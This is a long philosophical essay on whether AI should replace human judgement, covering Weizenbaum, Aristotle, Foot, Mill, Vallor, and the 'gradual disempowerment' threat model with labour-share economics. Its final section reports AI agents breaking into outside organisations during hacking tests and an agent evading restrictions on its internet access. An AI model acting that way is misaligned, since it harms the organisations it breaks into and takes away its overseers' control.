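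McCarthy also answered the argument from experience. He wrote that people who are deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to those of people who can see and hear, so an intelligence can have very different experience from most human beings and still understand them. The example shows that understanding people doesn't require sight or hearing. But a deaf and blind child has a human body, gets hungry and tired, and grows up among people who hold her and teach her by touch. The example doesn't show that understanding is possible without all of that. Language models might seem to be a better example for McCarthy, since they learn from a vast amount of human writing about hunger, grief and fear, but the two sides dispute whether reading about grief can replace grieving.

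Weizenbaum had called some research obscene, and McCarthy asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of not being guilty of it. The question exposes a weakness, because a rule about what computers ought not to do needs a clearer boundary than Weizenbaum supplied if it is to guide people. The phrase "tasks that demand wisdom" covers sentencing a murderer and leaves out adding up a bill, but it doesn't help a hospital manager decide whether a computer may sort the patients in an emergency department.

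In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) uses Weizenbaum's appeal to human dignity against him. Hibbard argues that dignity requires people to strive to understand why anything exists, and that they need AI to do so because human brains evolved to understand their immediate surroundings. This is a good reply to the view that dignity forbids all advanced AI, but Weizenbaum's claim was about particular tasks. A society could use AI to investigate the origin of the universe and still keep it out of the family courts. Hibbard himself calls letting machines decide to kill people a dangerous precedent.

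### The functionalist argument

Functionalists challenge the distinction between calculating and judging. They define a mental state by how it responds to evidence, interacts with other states and guides action, whatever it is made of. On this view, a system judges if it weighs the relevant considerations, recognises exceptional cases, changes its conclusion in response to a good objection and acts accordingly. Saying that such a system only simulates judgement would then be like saying that a pocket calculator only simulates addition.

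Hibbard argues that if minds have a physical basis, engineers will eventually build artificial ones. Neuroscientists have found detailed correlations between what happens in brains and what people and animals perceive, learn and do. He thinks these correlations would be absurd coincidences unless brains explain minds.

Weizenbaum's remark that a computer's decision is a logical process with only one possible outcome is at best a weak answer. Brains may be just as governed by physical law, and a language model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same question without the randomness making it any wiser.

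A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block causes functionalists more trouble. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of every conversation up to a certain length. It could discuss a difficult custody case as well as any judge, but it would only be looking up each reply. Functionalists can agree that this machine doesn't judge, because it lacks the right kind of process inside. But then they cannot use a system's answers to show that it judges. They have to know how it arrives at them, and Leo is right that researchers still know little about this. So neither side can yet settle the question for the AI systems that people use.

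### Whether the view predicts any failure

If the view is a prediction about what machines will do badly, results from 2026 bear on it. AI systems now solve research-level problems in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

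Those who think that machines only calculate can answer that mathematics has an agreed rule for telling whether a proof is correct, so finding one isn't judgement as defined here. This is partly right, but mathematicians also use judgement to decide which approach to a problem is promising, and a system that proves new results must have some substitute for it. People may also relabel each task as calculation once a machine has done it, so a prediction about machines' limits is only useful if those who make it say beforehand which tasks demand judgement.

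Research without an agreed test of success plausibly requires judgment. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents unpublished research questions in machine learning. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. This is what we would expect from Smith's distinction, since the agents managed the parts with clear criteria but fell short where they had to judge what was worth showing.

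This evidence is weak, though, because there were only two case studies and the original researchers may have preferred their own way of answering the questions. Reviewers also reject most of the papers that human researchers submit to leading conferences, and nobody concludes that those researchers are incapable of judgement. Even if the agents lacked judgement in July 2026, later ones may have it. Weizenbaum would have had to accept this, since he refused to argue from what computers couldn't yet do.

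His own argument does not imply any such failure. It would hold even if a computer gave the right answer every time, because it concerns the grounds of a decision and what the decision means to the people it affects. The evidence of 2026 therefore does not count against the argument, but nobody can use the argument to show that AI will make mistakes, and its defenders have to justify it as a claim about what people owe one another.

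Suppose two prisoners receive letters refusing them parole for identical reasons, and both refusals are correct. Three people read the first man's file, argued about it and might have been persuaded to give him a chance. Software produced the second man's letter, so he can reasonably say that nobody considered him. Leo's remark about hope applies here because parole partly expresses trust, and a forecast of reoffending, however accurate, does not express anyone's trust.

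But a prisoner may have good reason to prefer the software. The board may be prejudiced against people like him, or refuse more applications when its members are tired. Being judged by a person has some value, but not enough to make up for several extra years in prison. Weizenbaum's "no human being should be willing to accept" is therefore too strong, at least when the software decides on relevant grounds and the human alternative is bad.

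His argument is also much weaker for most of what doctors do, since few patients would feel wronged to learn that software chose their ointment. Any loss from nobody exercising judgement in such cases probably falls on the dermatologist who used to exercise it.

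## The view that people flourish by using their own intelligence

If software treats a hospital's patients as well as its doctors did, the patients have lost little, but the doctors no longer do what they trained to do. Whether the doctors' lives are worse for it depends on premise (1), that people need to exercise their own judgement to flourish. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC, gives the best-known argument for this premise, which is that living well is something a person does rather than something she has.

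### The function argument

Aristotle begins with a word on which everyone agrees. The highest good is *eudaimonia*, which translators render as happiness or flourishing. But people disagree about what it consists in, and the same man may identify it with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. Aristotle tries to settle the matter by asking what the function of a human being is. The Greek word for function, *ergon*, also means work or characteristic activity. His argument runs as follows:

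1. If something has a characteristic activity, its good lies in doing that activity well. A good lyre-player, for example, plays the lyre well.
2. Human beings have a characteristic activity, as carpenters and tanners do, and as eyes, hands and feet do.
3. The activity isn't feeding and growing, which plants also do, or perceiving, which horses and oxen also do. What remains is a life of action guided by reason.
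4. Living such a life, in the proper sense, means using reason and not merely possessing it.
5. To do an activity well is to do it with the excellence, or virtue, that belongs to it.
6. The good for a human being is therefore activity guided by reason and done with virtue, over a complete life.

The claim that human beings have a function is weak as it stands. Carpenters have a function because people want tables, and eyes have one because they serve a body, but human beings weren't made to fill a demand and aren't organs of anything larger. The claim is more plausible if a function is only the activity around which a kind of life is organised.

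The search for what is peculiar to human beings is also open to attack. Bernard Williams objected in *Morality* (1972) that human beings are just as distinctive in making fire and in killing things for fun. And if AI can reason, reasoning isn't peculiar to human beings. This would not have troubled Aristotle, who says in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that some things, such as the heavenly bodies, are far more divine than man, and that what is good differs for men and for fishes. His argument works better if reasoning matters because it shapes everything else people do. Unlike a hungry horse, a hungry mother decides whether to eat the last of the bread or leave it for her son. If she decides such things badly, she lives badly, even if other things can reason too.

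If flourishing is an activity, nobody can do it for someone else. Aristotle says that the crowns at Olympia go to those who compete, not to the strongest and most beautiful people present. He also says that no one would call a man happy who had every virtue but slept all his life. VanderWeele applies this idea to AI, arguing that people cannot expect to flourish if they outsource their reasoning, their responsibility or their sense of wonder. An AI can give someone the conclusion she would have reached, but she misses the reasoning, which on this view is part of flourishing.

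But the argument protects less than it may seem to. Aristotle distinguishes making, which aims at a product, from acting, which is its own end. He holds that a product is better than the activity that produces it, and his first example is medicine, whose end is health. If a machine made people healthier than doctors do, medicine would have succeeded by its own standard, and a doctor who missed the pleasure of diagnosis could not object on medicine's behalf. In the *Politics*, he remarks that masters would need no slaves if shuttles wove by themselves, and he mentions no loss to the weavers.

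A doctor also often has to act during her day, such as by admitting a mistake to a patient or standing up to a surgeon who cuts corners. No machine can do these things for her in the sense that matters here, though she might find as many chances to be honest and brave in some other life. The function argument shows that she cannot hand over her whole life to machines, but it doesn't show how much of it she can.

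### Why not simply obey someone wiser?

Aristotle asks whether people need practical wisdom of their own. People who want to be healthy do what a doctor tells them instead of learning medicine, so people who lack practical wisdom could apparently just obey those who have it. Someone who proposes to follow an AI's advice on how to live is making the same suggestion, with an AI as the adviser.

Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* defines practical wisdom as the ability to deliberate well about what makes for a good life as a whole. This requires knowledge of particulars as well as general principles. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make anyone healthy than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. People learn such particulars from experience, which takes time, so Aristotle thinks the young can be mathematicians but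 not practically wise. He adds that in subjects that depend on experience, the young can use the proper language without conviction.

Virtue, too, comes from practice. Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. He adds that people also become bad builders by building, so practice without correction can make someone worse. A mother who decides for herself whether to make her frightened son go to a party knows by the evening whether she read him correctly, and if she didn't, she has to comfort him. If she does what an AI tells her, she mostly learns whether the AI read him correctly.

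Aristotle answers that obedience leads a person to act rightly but doesn't make him good. Someone who does what is just unwillingly, in ignorance, or for some ulterior reason isn't yet just. He has to choose the act for its own sake, which requires him to see what is just about it. Aristotle adds that practical wisdom would be worth having even if it produced nothing, because it is the excellence of a part of the person.

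This answer is about the character of the person who decides, and leaves out the people her decisions affect. If the AI's judgements about the boy are better than his mother's, he benefits when she obeys it. If she harmed him by insisting on her own judgement in order to acquire practical wisdom, she would be showing very little of it. But she can also ask the AI for advice, weigh the answer and sometimes reject it, and she would still be deliberating. Aristotle says that people call in others to help them deliberate when they distrust themselves on an important question. He quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranked the man who listens to good advice just below the man who works everything out for himself.

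The popular proposal that people should set the goals and leave AI to work out the means fits badly with Aristotle's account, in which people deliberate about means and not about ends. Aristotle calls the desire for an end a wish, and says that we can wish for things we cannot affect, such as the victory of a particular athlete, but can choose only what we can bring about ourselves. A man who tells an AI to keep his mother happy, and lets it arrange the calls, presents and visits, is somewhat like the athlete's supporter. Aristotle does count what our friends do for us as something we can bring about, since the initiative is ours, so the son has made one choice. But he has missed hundreds of smaller choices from which he might have learned what makes his mother happy.

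### Does it matter that human intelligence is natural?

Aristotle's case against obedience does not depend on where human intelligence came from. But some philosophers do draw standards from nature. The British philosopher Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), and the American philosopher Michael Thompson, in *Life and Action* (2008), derive them from a living thing's form of life.

Thompson considers sentences such as "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying". This sentence is true even though most mayflies die before they can breed, because it describes how mayflies live rather than what all or most of them do. An individual mayfly can fall short of it. Foot calls a wolf defective if it feeds with the pack but takes no part in the hunt, and she argues that human vices are defects of the same logical kind. Human beings depend on trusting one another's word, so a person who breaks promises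 lacks something human beings need, just as an owl that cannot see in the dark lacks something owls need.

Human beings also have long childhoods and live by teaching, arguing and making agreements. On Foot's account, then, someone who could not weigh reasons would lack something human beings need, whether or not other beings can do so.

Forms of life change, which is a difficulty for Foot's view. Dogs descend from wolves, but a dog that cannot hunt isn't defective, because people feed it. If machines did people's reasoning for them for ten generations, a person who could not reason might be no more defective than the dog. Foot could reply that human good is more than whatever keeps the species going, since human beings can ask whether their way of life is good. This reply is fair, but it relies on the value of reasoning rather than on facts about the species.

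In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), the American political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to parents who would use genetic engineering to design their children, because he thinks they treat human abilities as products of the will rather than as gifts. He argues that people who see their talents as gifts are humbler and more willing to share with those less lucky. He thinks an atheist can accept this too, since a gift may simply be something that isn't wholly one's own doing.

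Sandel objects to remaking human abilities, but AI that does people's work for them leaves their abilities unchanged, as chess programs did with people's talent for chess. Pfau (2024), in *Grandeur et Misère de l'Homme*, nevertheless groups AI with gene editing as technologies that replace "our given nature" with counterfeits, and urges people to cultivate the gift within that nature instead. Following Augustine and Pascal, he thinks people are by nature distractible, greedy and violent, and that AI attracts them partly because they are aware of these failings.

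A talent for music and childhood leukaemia are both unchosen. Sandel accepts medicine because it restores health, so he needs a criterion other than being unchosen to decide which traits and conditions deserve respect.

The classic attack on all such arguments is John Stuart Mill's essay *On Nature*, published in 1874, the year after his death. Mill distinguishes two meanings of the word "nature". In the first, nature is everything that exists, with all its powers. Houses, steam engines and the human planning that goes into them are then natural, and a data centre would be too. Telling people to follow nature in this sense is pointless, because they cannot do anything else. In the second, nature is whatever happens without human intervention. People depart from it whenever they plough a field or put on clothes, and all useful action consists in improving it. Mill argues that anyone who took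 nature in this sense as a model would be a monster, since it kills everybody, many after long torture.

Mill thinks the same of human nature. He finds hardly anything valuable in it except capacities, which are worth little without training. Courage, he says, requires overcoming fear, and children have to learn even to be clean. Some of his evidence is worthless, such as his assertion that savages are always liars, but the argument holds without it. A judge's ability to weigh evidence depends on writing, law schools and centuries of recorded cases, all of which people made. So the intelligence that defenders of the replacement claim want to protect is already partly artificial.

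Aristotle could accept most of this. He says the virtues arise neither by nature nor against it, because nature gives people the capacity for them and habit develops that capacity. Foot can accept much of it too, since she never argues that a trait is good because nobody interfered with it. But Mill also objects to people who take only some parts of nature as a model, because their choice is either arbitrary or guided by a standard they already hold. Foot faces this objection when she counts keeping promises, but not cruelty, towards the good of the human form of life.

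If natural origin doesn't matter, nobody can object to AI merely because it is artificial, or to a brain implant that helps a woman reason better, provided that she does the reasoning. The only part of the replacement claim left is that a person is harmed when she stops using her own intelligence. She would be harmed equally if she let a priest or a husband decide everything for her, though an AI, unlike them, could advise a billion people at once.

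Mill himself believed in this harm. In *On Liberty* (1859) he wrote that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He also imagined automatons in human form that built houses, fought battles and tried legal cases. He thought that replacing even the people of his own day with them would be a considerable loss, though he considered those people stunted. So someone who gives nature no authority can still accept most of the replacement claim. But she will find it harder to say why future beings who reason and choose should be human, and supporters of succession say that they needn't be.

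### Moral deskilling

Mill recommended that educators starve bad instincts by disuse, but disuse may weaken good capacities just as easily. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that technology could affect moral skills much as automation affected factory work, where it devalued the practical knowledge of machinists and artisans while creating a demand for new skills in engineering and offices. Her examples come from automated weapons, new media and social robots.

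Moral skills include noticing that someone is ashamed, or knowing when to stop talking. Vallor thinks practical wisdom requires such skills. People acquire them through repeated practice in particular settings, so they may lose the skills or never acquire them if a machine takes over what people did there. Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, applies the argument to AI that makes decisions. He expects such AI to weaken people's moral skills unless they make an effort to prevent this.

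In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor compares current AI to a mirror because it reflects patterns in what people have already said and done. She thinks that people who mistake the reflection for a mind may lose confidence in their own ability to decide what to become. They would then look to the past for guidance on problems, such as climate change, that require them to live differently.

Her argument is easier to assess in a particular case. A young carer starts work in a home for people with dementia, where a woman asks every afternoon when her husband is coming. The carer tells her that he died six years ago, and she weeps as if he had died that day. The next afternoon the carer says he is at work, and the woman waits by the door until dark. After a few weeks the carer tries asking what he was like, and the woman talks about him happily for half an hour. The carer has begun to recognize when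 a question is really a request for company. A year later, when a man in the home stops eating and his daughter demands a feeding tube, the carer has some idea of how to support them both.

Suppose that before the carer arrived, the home had installed a system that talks to residents through a tablet. It can answer the question about the husband as often as the woman asks, and it soon finds the answer that calms her while the carer does the laundry. The residents may well be happier. But when the man's daughter wants to speak to a human being, the carer has never had such a conversation, though she may remember some phrases from a training course. A colleague who had these conversations for twenty years will probably keep much of her skill for a while, but once she retires, nobody in the home can teach it.

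Vallor's earlier paper *Carebots and Caregivers* argues that philosophers writing about care robots had neglected the value of caring to the carer. She wants people to weigh this alongside the effects on those who receive care. Her demand has to be this modest, because a home cannot leave a woman weeping so that its staff may learn. Carers also don't learn from every hard conversation, and by the fortieth afternoon the question about the husband may only make them weary.

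The home could therefore leave the fortieth afternoon to the tablet and give the carer more time with the man's daughter. Or the system could play a distressed relative, let the carer practise and then tell her what she missed. Vallor allows for such upskilling, but she thought in 2015 that neither markets nor culture was pushing technology that way. In the abstract of a lecture published by the University of Oslo, she asks whether machines that are humane towards people are a better goal than machines that help people become more humane.

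Zepf and Colley (2025), in *Human Authenticity and Flourishing in an AI-Driven World*, suggest that AI should take over what its user finds routine and stay out of personal relationships and emotional support. Some people find cooking a chore, for example, while others flourish in it. They illustrate the danger with a story set in 2035, in which a man named Edmund sends a digital clone to his nephew's birthday party and receives loving messages that an AI has invented in his children's names. The suggestion is sensible for cooking, but hard conversations are among the things people would most like to be rid of, and a tired carer may sincerely call them routine.

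Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right traits. In the care home, the manager might use the tablets as a reason to halve the afternoon staff, and then even the colleague with twenty years' experience would have no time for the man's daughter. Both explanations could be true of the same home, but the remedy would be more practice for carers on Vallor's account and more carers on the shift on Hovd's.

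Vallor argues that people who rely on AI could lose moral skill, but researchers would have to measure whether they do. The harm also depends on how far moral skill carries over from one part of life to another. The carer may learn to have hard conversations by having them with her sister, in which case the tablet at work does her less harm. If an AI also writes her messages to her sister, she loses that practice too.

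### Whose lives the view leaves out

Many people have little room for judgement even now. In some warehouses, workers carry scanners that show which shelf to go to next and how long they have to get there. Aristotle was untroubled by such lives. He wrote that a slave can enjoy bodily pleasures as much as the best man, but that nobody grants a slave a share in happiness unless he also grants him a share in human life. If flourishing requires the leisure of a Greek citizen, most people who ever lived didn't flourish, so AI cannot take flourishing away from them.

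Flourishing more plausibly requires less than this. The warehouse worker decides whether to lend his brother money and how strict to be with his daughter, and he probably deliberates about his wages more carefully than a rich man does. Aristotle himself says that happiness is open to anyone who isn't "maimed" in his potential for virtue. But the objection shows that defenders of this view have to compare the judgement AI displaces with the judgement it leaves room for. Software that replaces the worker at the shelves displaces very little judgement, and could give him time to use more of it, provided he still has an income. Software that tells him how to bring up his daughter displaces more, although nobody loses a job. Defenders should therefore welcome some AI that replaces human work, such as the software at the shelves.

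Aristotle's word "maimed" raises a more painful objection. If people flourish by reasoning, those with severe cognitive disabilities seem to count for less, and Foot's talk of defects makes it sound worse. Defenders can separate a person's worth from her flourishing, as the Vatican does in holding that worth doesn't depend on skills. They can then say that everyone is owed equal respect, but their view still implies that some people's lives go badly. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, has described Sesha's delight in music and her affection for the people around her. Kittay objects to philosophers who measure such lives by the capacity to reason.

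Defenders of this view could agree with Kittay that affection and the enjoyment of music are ways of flourishing. But if her daughter Sesha can live well with little reasoning, perhaps everyone else could live well after letting machines reason for them.

This doesn't follow if what is good for a person depends on what she is able to do. A pianist who loses the use of her hands has suffered a loss that someone who never played has not. Many people with cognitive disabilities also want to use the judgement they have. The United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people, adopted in 2006, requires states to support them in exercising their legal capacity, and the committee that monitors it wants such support to replace guardianship. A woman with Down's syndrome who chooses a flat with her sister's help exercises her own judgement, which she would not do if a guardian chose a better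 flat for her.

Campaigners for supported decision-making distinguish helping people decide from deciding for them, which resembles the distinction between AI that assists human intelligence and AI that replaces it. Software could also give this kind of help. Zepf and Colley mention systems that help people with dementia remember and reflect, and such a system might let someone in the early stages keep managing their own money.

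Premise (1) is easier to defend if it claims only that each person flourishes partly by using the abilities she has. This is weaker than Aristotle's conclusion, because it allows that better health or company might make up for some lost judgement. It also doesn't explain the good of someone who cannot make any decisions. But it applies to most people with disabilities as well as to doctors. A carer who picks out a man's clothes every morning because she is quicker at it takes something from him, even if he ends up better dressed.

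## How replacing people could cost humanity control of its institutions

A man whose carer picks out his clothes can still complain to the manager, who has a reason to listen as long as the home needs his fees. Much of people's influence over institutions works this way, because employers need their work, shops need their custom and governments need their taxes. If AI took over the work, people could lose this influence even if every machine did its job well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss happening step by step across economies, states and cultures. The danger it describes is mainly to people's power to decide their own future, which is the concern of the authority reading of the replacement claim.

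### The six claims

The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems working for them in two ways. They do it explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because the systems rely on their labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
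4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can cause losses in the others.
6. If people lose influence over enough of them, they can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

None of these claims requires an AI to deceive anyone or want power. A firm replaces its accountants because software is cheaper, and a ministry replaces its clerks because software is faster. Each decision may be sensible for whoever makes it.

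The second claim is the most original and the hardest to test. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit influence because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. That also means nobody has seen what happens when it disappears, so the best anyone can do is look at institutions that needed people somewhat less than usual.

### Why institutions have needed people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. A woman can buy coffee because farmers, dockers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. She can influence companies deliberately by going on strike or boycotting them, but she also influences them just by spending her wages, because firms make what people with wages will buy. If AI does her job and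 she has no other income, firms have no reason to consider what she wants.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect firms to replace people with AI. A firm that insists on human supervision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Training a worker takes years, whereas a firm can copy a trained AI for the cost of running it. Firms that employ people must also deal with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which have equivalents for AI. And once people expect machines to take over a kind of work, fewer of them train for it, so employers have fewer people to hire and automate the work sooner. Dermatologists, for example, could become scarce before software is good enough to replace them.

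States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted a productive workforce had to pay for schools, and Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as countries where education helped bring about democracy two generations later. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him. In Moscow in August 1991, a coup failed partly because officers would not storm the parliament building. An automated police force would have no officers who could refuse, and it could also identify the organisers of a protest before anyone reached the street.

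Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens, are the nearest thing to a test. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states can buy the loyalty of soldiers and elites and give less attention to everyone else. But political scientists disagree about whether oil itself makes governments less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens, at least if the institutions come first.

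Pensioners are another difficult case for the second claim. Most no longer work, yet politicians in rich democracies court them more than almost anyone, because they vote. Kulveit and his co-authors could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that no country has ever consisted entirely of pensioners. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't settle how much of people's power comes from being needed and how much from the vote.

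In the argument about culture, ideas and practices spread from person to person. A religion or diet that ruined everyone who adopted it would run out of followers, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems also write, select and pass on ideas, a harmful idea could spread without many human followers. The paper's example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' systems can now easily take on the same character. It's a weak example of people losing influence, since people's enjoyment of the posts made them spread.

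### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these systems would correct one another. If people who lost their jobs to AI voted for a government that taxed the owners of AI and paid everyone an income, they argue, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens, whose taxes used to fund the government, would depend on it for income when it needed them least, and it could threaten to stop paying them.

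Influence in one part of society, such as the economy, also carries over to others, such as law and culture, whether or not this helps people. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from automation could do the same by lobbying against limits on AI and paying for campaigns that make human work look old-fashioned.

But the same connections can work in people's favour. Voters who still have power can protect wages, and workers who still have wages can pay for newspapers and unions that protect the vote. Systems connected in this way may stay in a good state if they start in one. So the fifth claim shows that a large enough loss in one system would endanger the others, but it gives no reason to expect the first loss. Expecting that loss requires evidence that AI is taking over people's work and that nobody can stop it.

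### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome they call relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today while controlling a shrinking part of the economy. People might live on dividends or a state income while most economic activity serves purposes they neither chose nor understand. The paper compares this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Artists from these peoples have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

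In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems or their owners outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making necessities for customers who can't pay. Cheap entertainment might remain plentiful. The paper compares people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they can neither understand nor influence.

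On the survival reading of the replacement claim, only absolute disempowerment is a danger.

Either outcome could be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegating decisions to AI isn't enough to establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions able to change the arrangement. A defender of the thesis has to show how people would lose all three. The most plausible way is by losing skills that are hard to recover (premise 3). An automated army that protected the new arrangement would also make it harder to reverse.

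### A simple model of labour's share

Whether people end up poor or only less influential depends partly on how much income goes to workers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in work including *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), treat production as a set of tasks, each of which either people or machines do. In the simplest case, buyers spend the same amount on every task, so labour's share of income equals the share of tasks people do. Let *s* be that share. Automation moves a share *a* of tasks from people to machines, while a share *n* of new tasks, which only people can do, takes the place of old tasks that machines did. Labour's new share is then:

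*s′* = *s* − *a* + *n*

If people start with 60 per cent of tasks, lose 20 percentage points to automation and gain 5 from new human tasks, labour's share falls to 45 per cent.

Workers could still earn more in total if the economy grew enough. Total wages are *s* times total income, so if *s* fell from 60 to 45 per cent, total wages would still rise as long as total income grew by more than a third (60/45 ≈ 1.33). Further automation would require more growth. If people kept only 6 per cent of tasks, total income would have to grow tenfold for total wages to stay the same. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. If that is right, workers might welcome automation for years before it harmed them.

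Critics can say that *n* has always been large. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, so people could move to more complex ones. If AI can do nearly all thinking work, it can also do most new tasks as soon as someone invents them, so *n* falls towards zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that even before modern AI, automation in the United States had sped up over three decades while the creation of new human tasks had slowed.

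The simplest case may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that buyers divide their spending among tasks in fixed proportions. As factory goods became cheaper, people spent a larger share of their income on teachers and nurses. If people spend more on what only humans can provide, labour's share of income will be larger than its share of tasks. The size of the difference depends on how often people insist on a human when a machine would do the job better and more cheaply.

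### How much work has AI taken over?

AI companies have gone furthest in handing work to AI. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

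These are the companies' own figures about products they sell, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading the work. Even if the figures are accurate, the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure the share of decisions it makes. A programmer who tells an AI what she wants, reads its code and rejects half of it may still be exercising her judgement. The research figure is more worrying for defenders of human judgement, because leading a project includes deciding what to try next.

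More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching increase in downloads. Something other than writing code was evidently limiting how much software programmers released.

Elsewhere the change has been slower. The share of American firms that reported using AI on the same Census question rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). That is fast growth for a new technology, but nearly four in five firms still don't report using AI, and those that use it may not have replaced anyone. Large companies are further along. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*,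 40 per cent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent, which is evidence against the idea that market pressure already forces everyone to automate.

The best-known evidence of lost jobs concerns young workers. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They don't claim that AI is putting people in general out of work, and the title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*. In a 2025 version of the study, they found the decline mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate work rather than to help them do it. This is what one would expect if AI that replaces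 people and AI that assists them have different effects.

Other explanations are possible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped recruiting. Advertised vacancies for programmers began to fall that year, before ChatGPT could have replaced many of them. The 2025 study partly addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm, which rules out shocks that affect all of a firm's staff equally. But a firm may still have decided to hire fewer juniors in exactly these jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

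Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no such effect in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found practically no change in earnings or hours, even among heavy chatbot users. But their data end in 2024, when AI systems were much weaker, and how easily employers can dismiss people varies by country. The evidence so far is consistent with AI making it harder for some young people to start a career. This is a smaller loss than the one Kulveit and his co-authors fear, but the next generation of experts would come from the people it affects.

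### Can competitors hold back?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that even companies that would prefer to keep their employees may have to replace them once their rivals automate. The same reasoning applies to states that compete for military power. If this reasoning is right, persuading one company or country of the danger achieves little.

In February 2026 Anthropic seemed to confirm this. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version of its safety policy said it would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company still thought the danger was real but didn't want to be the only one to stop.

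But that summer, two AI companies slowed some of their own work after their models broke into other organisations. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations in tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do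 the same. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved a model planned for October.

So rivals can hold back, at least for weeks, but they kept releasing products. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest training run, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, and in early October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The United States and China have also agreed to hold talks on AI, and the next exchange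 is due by November.

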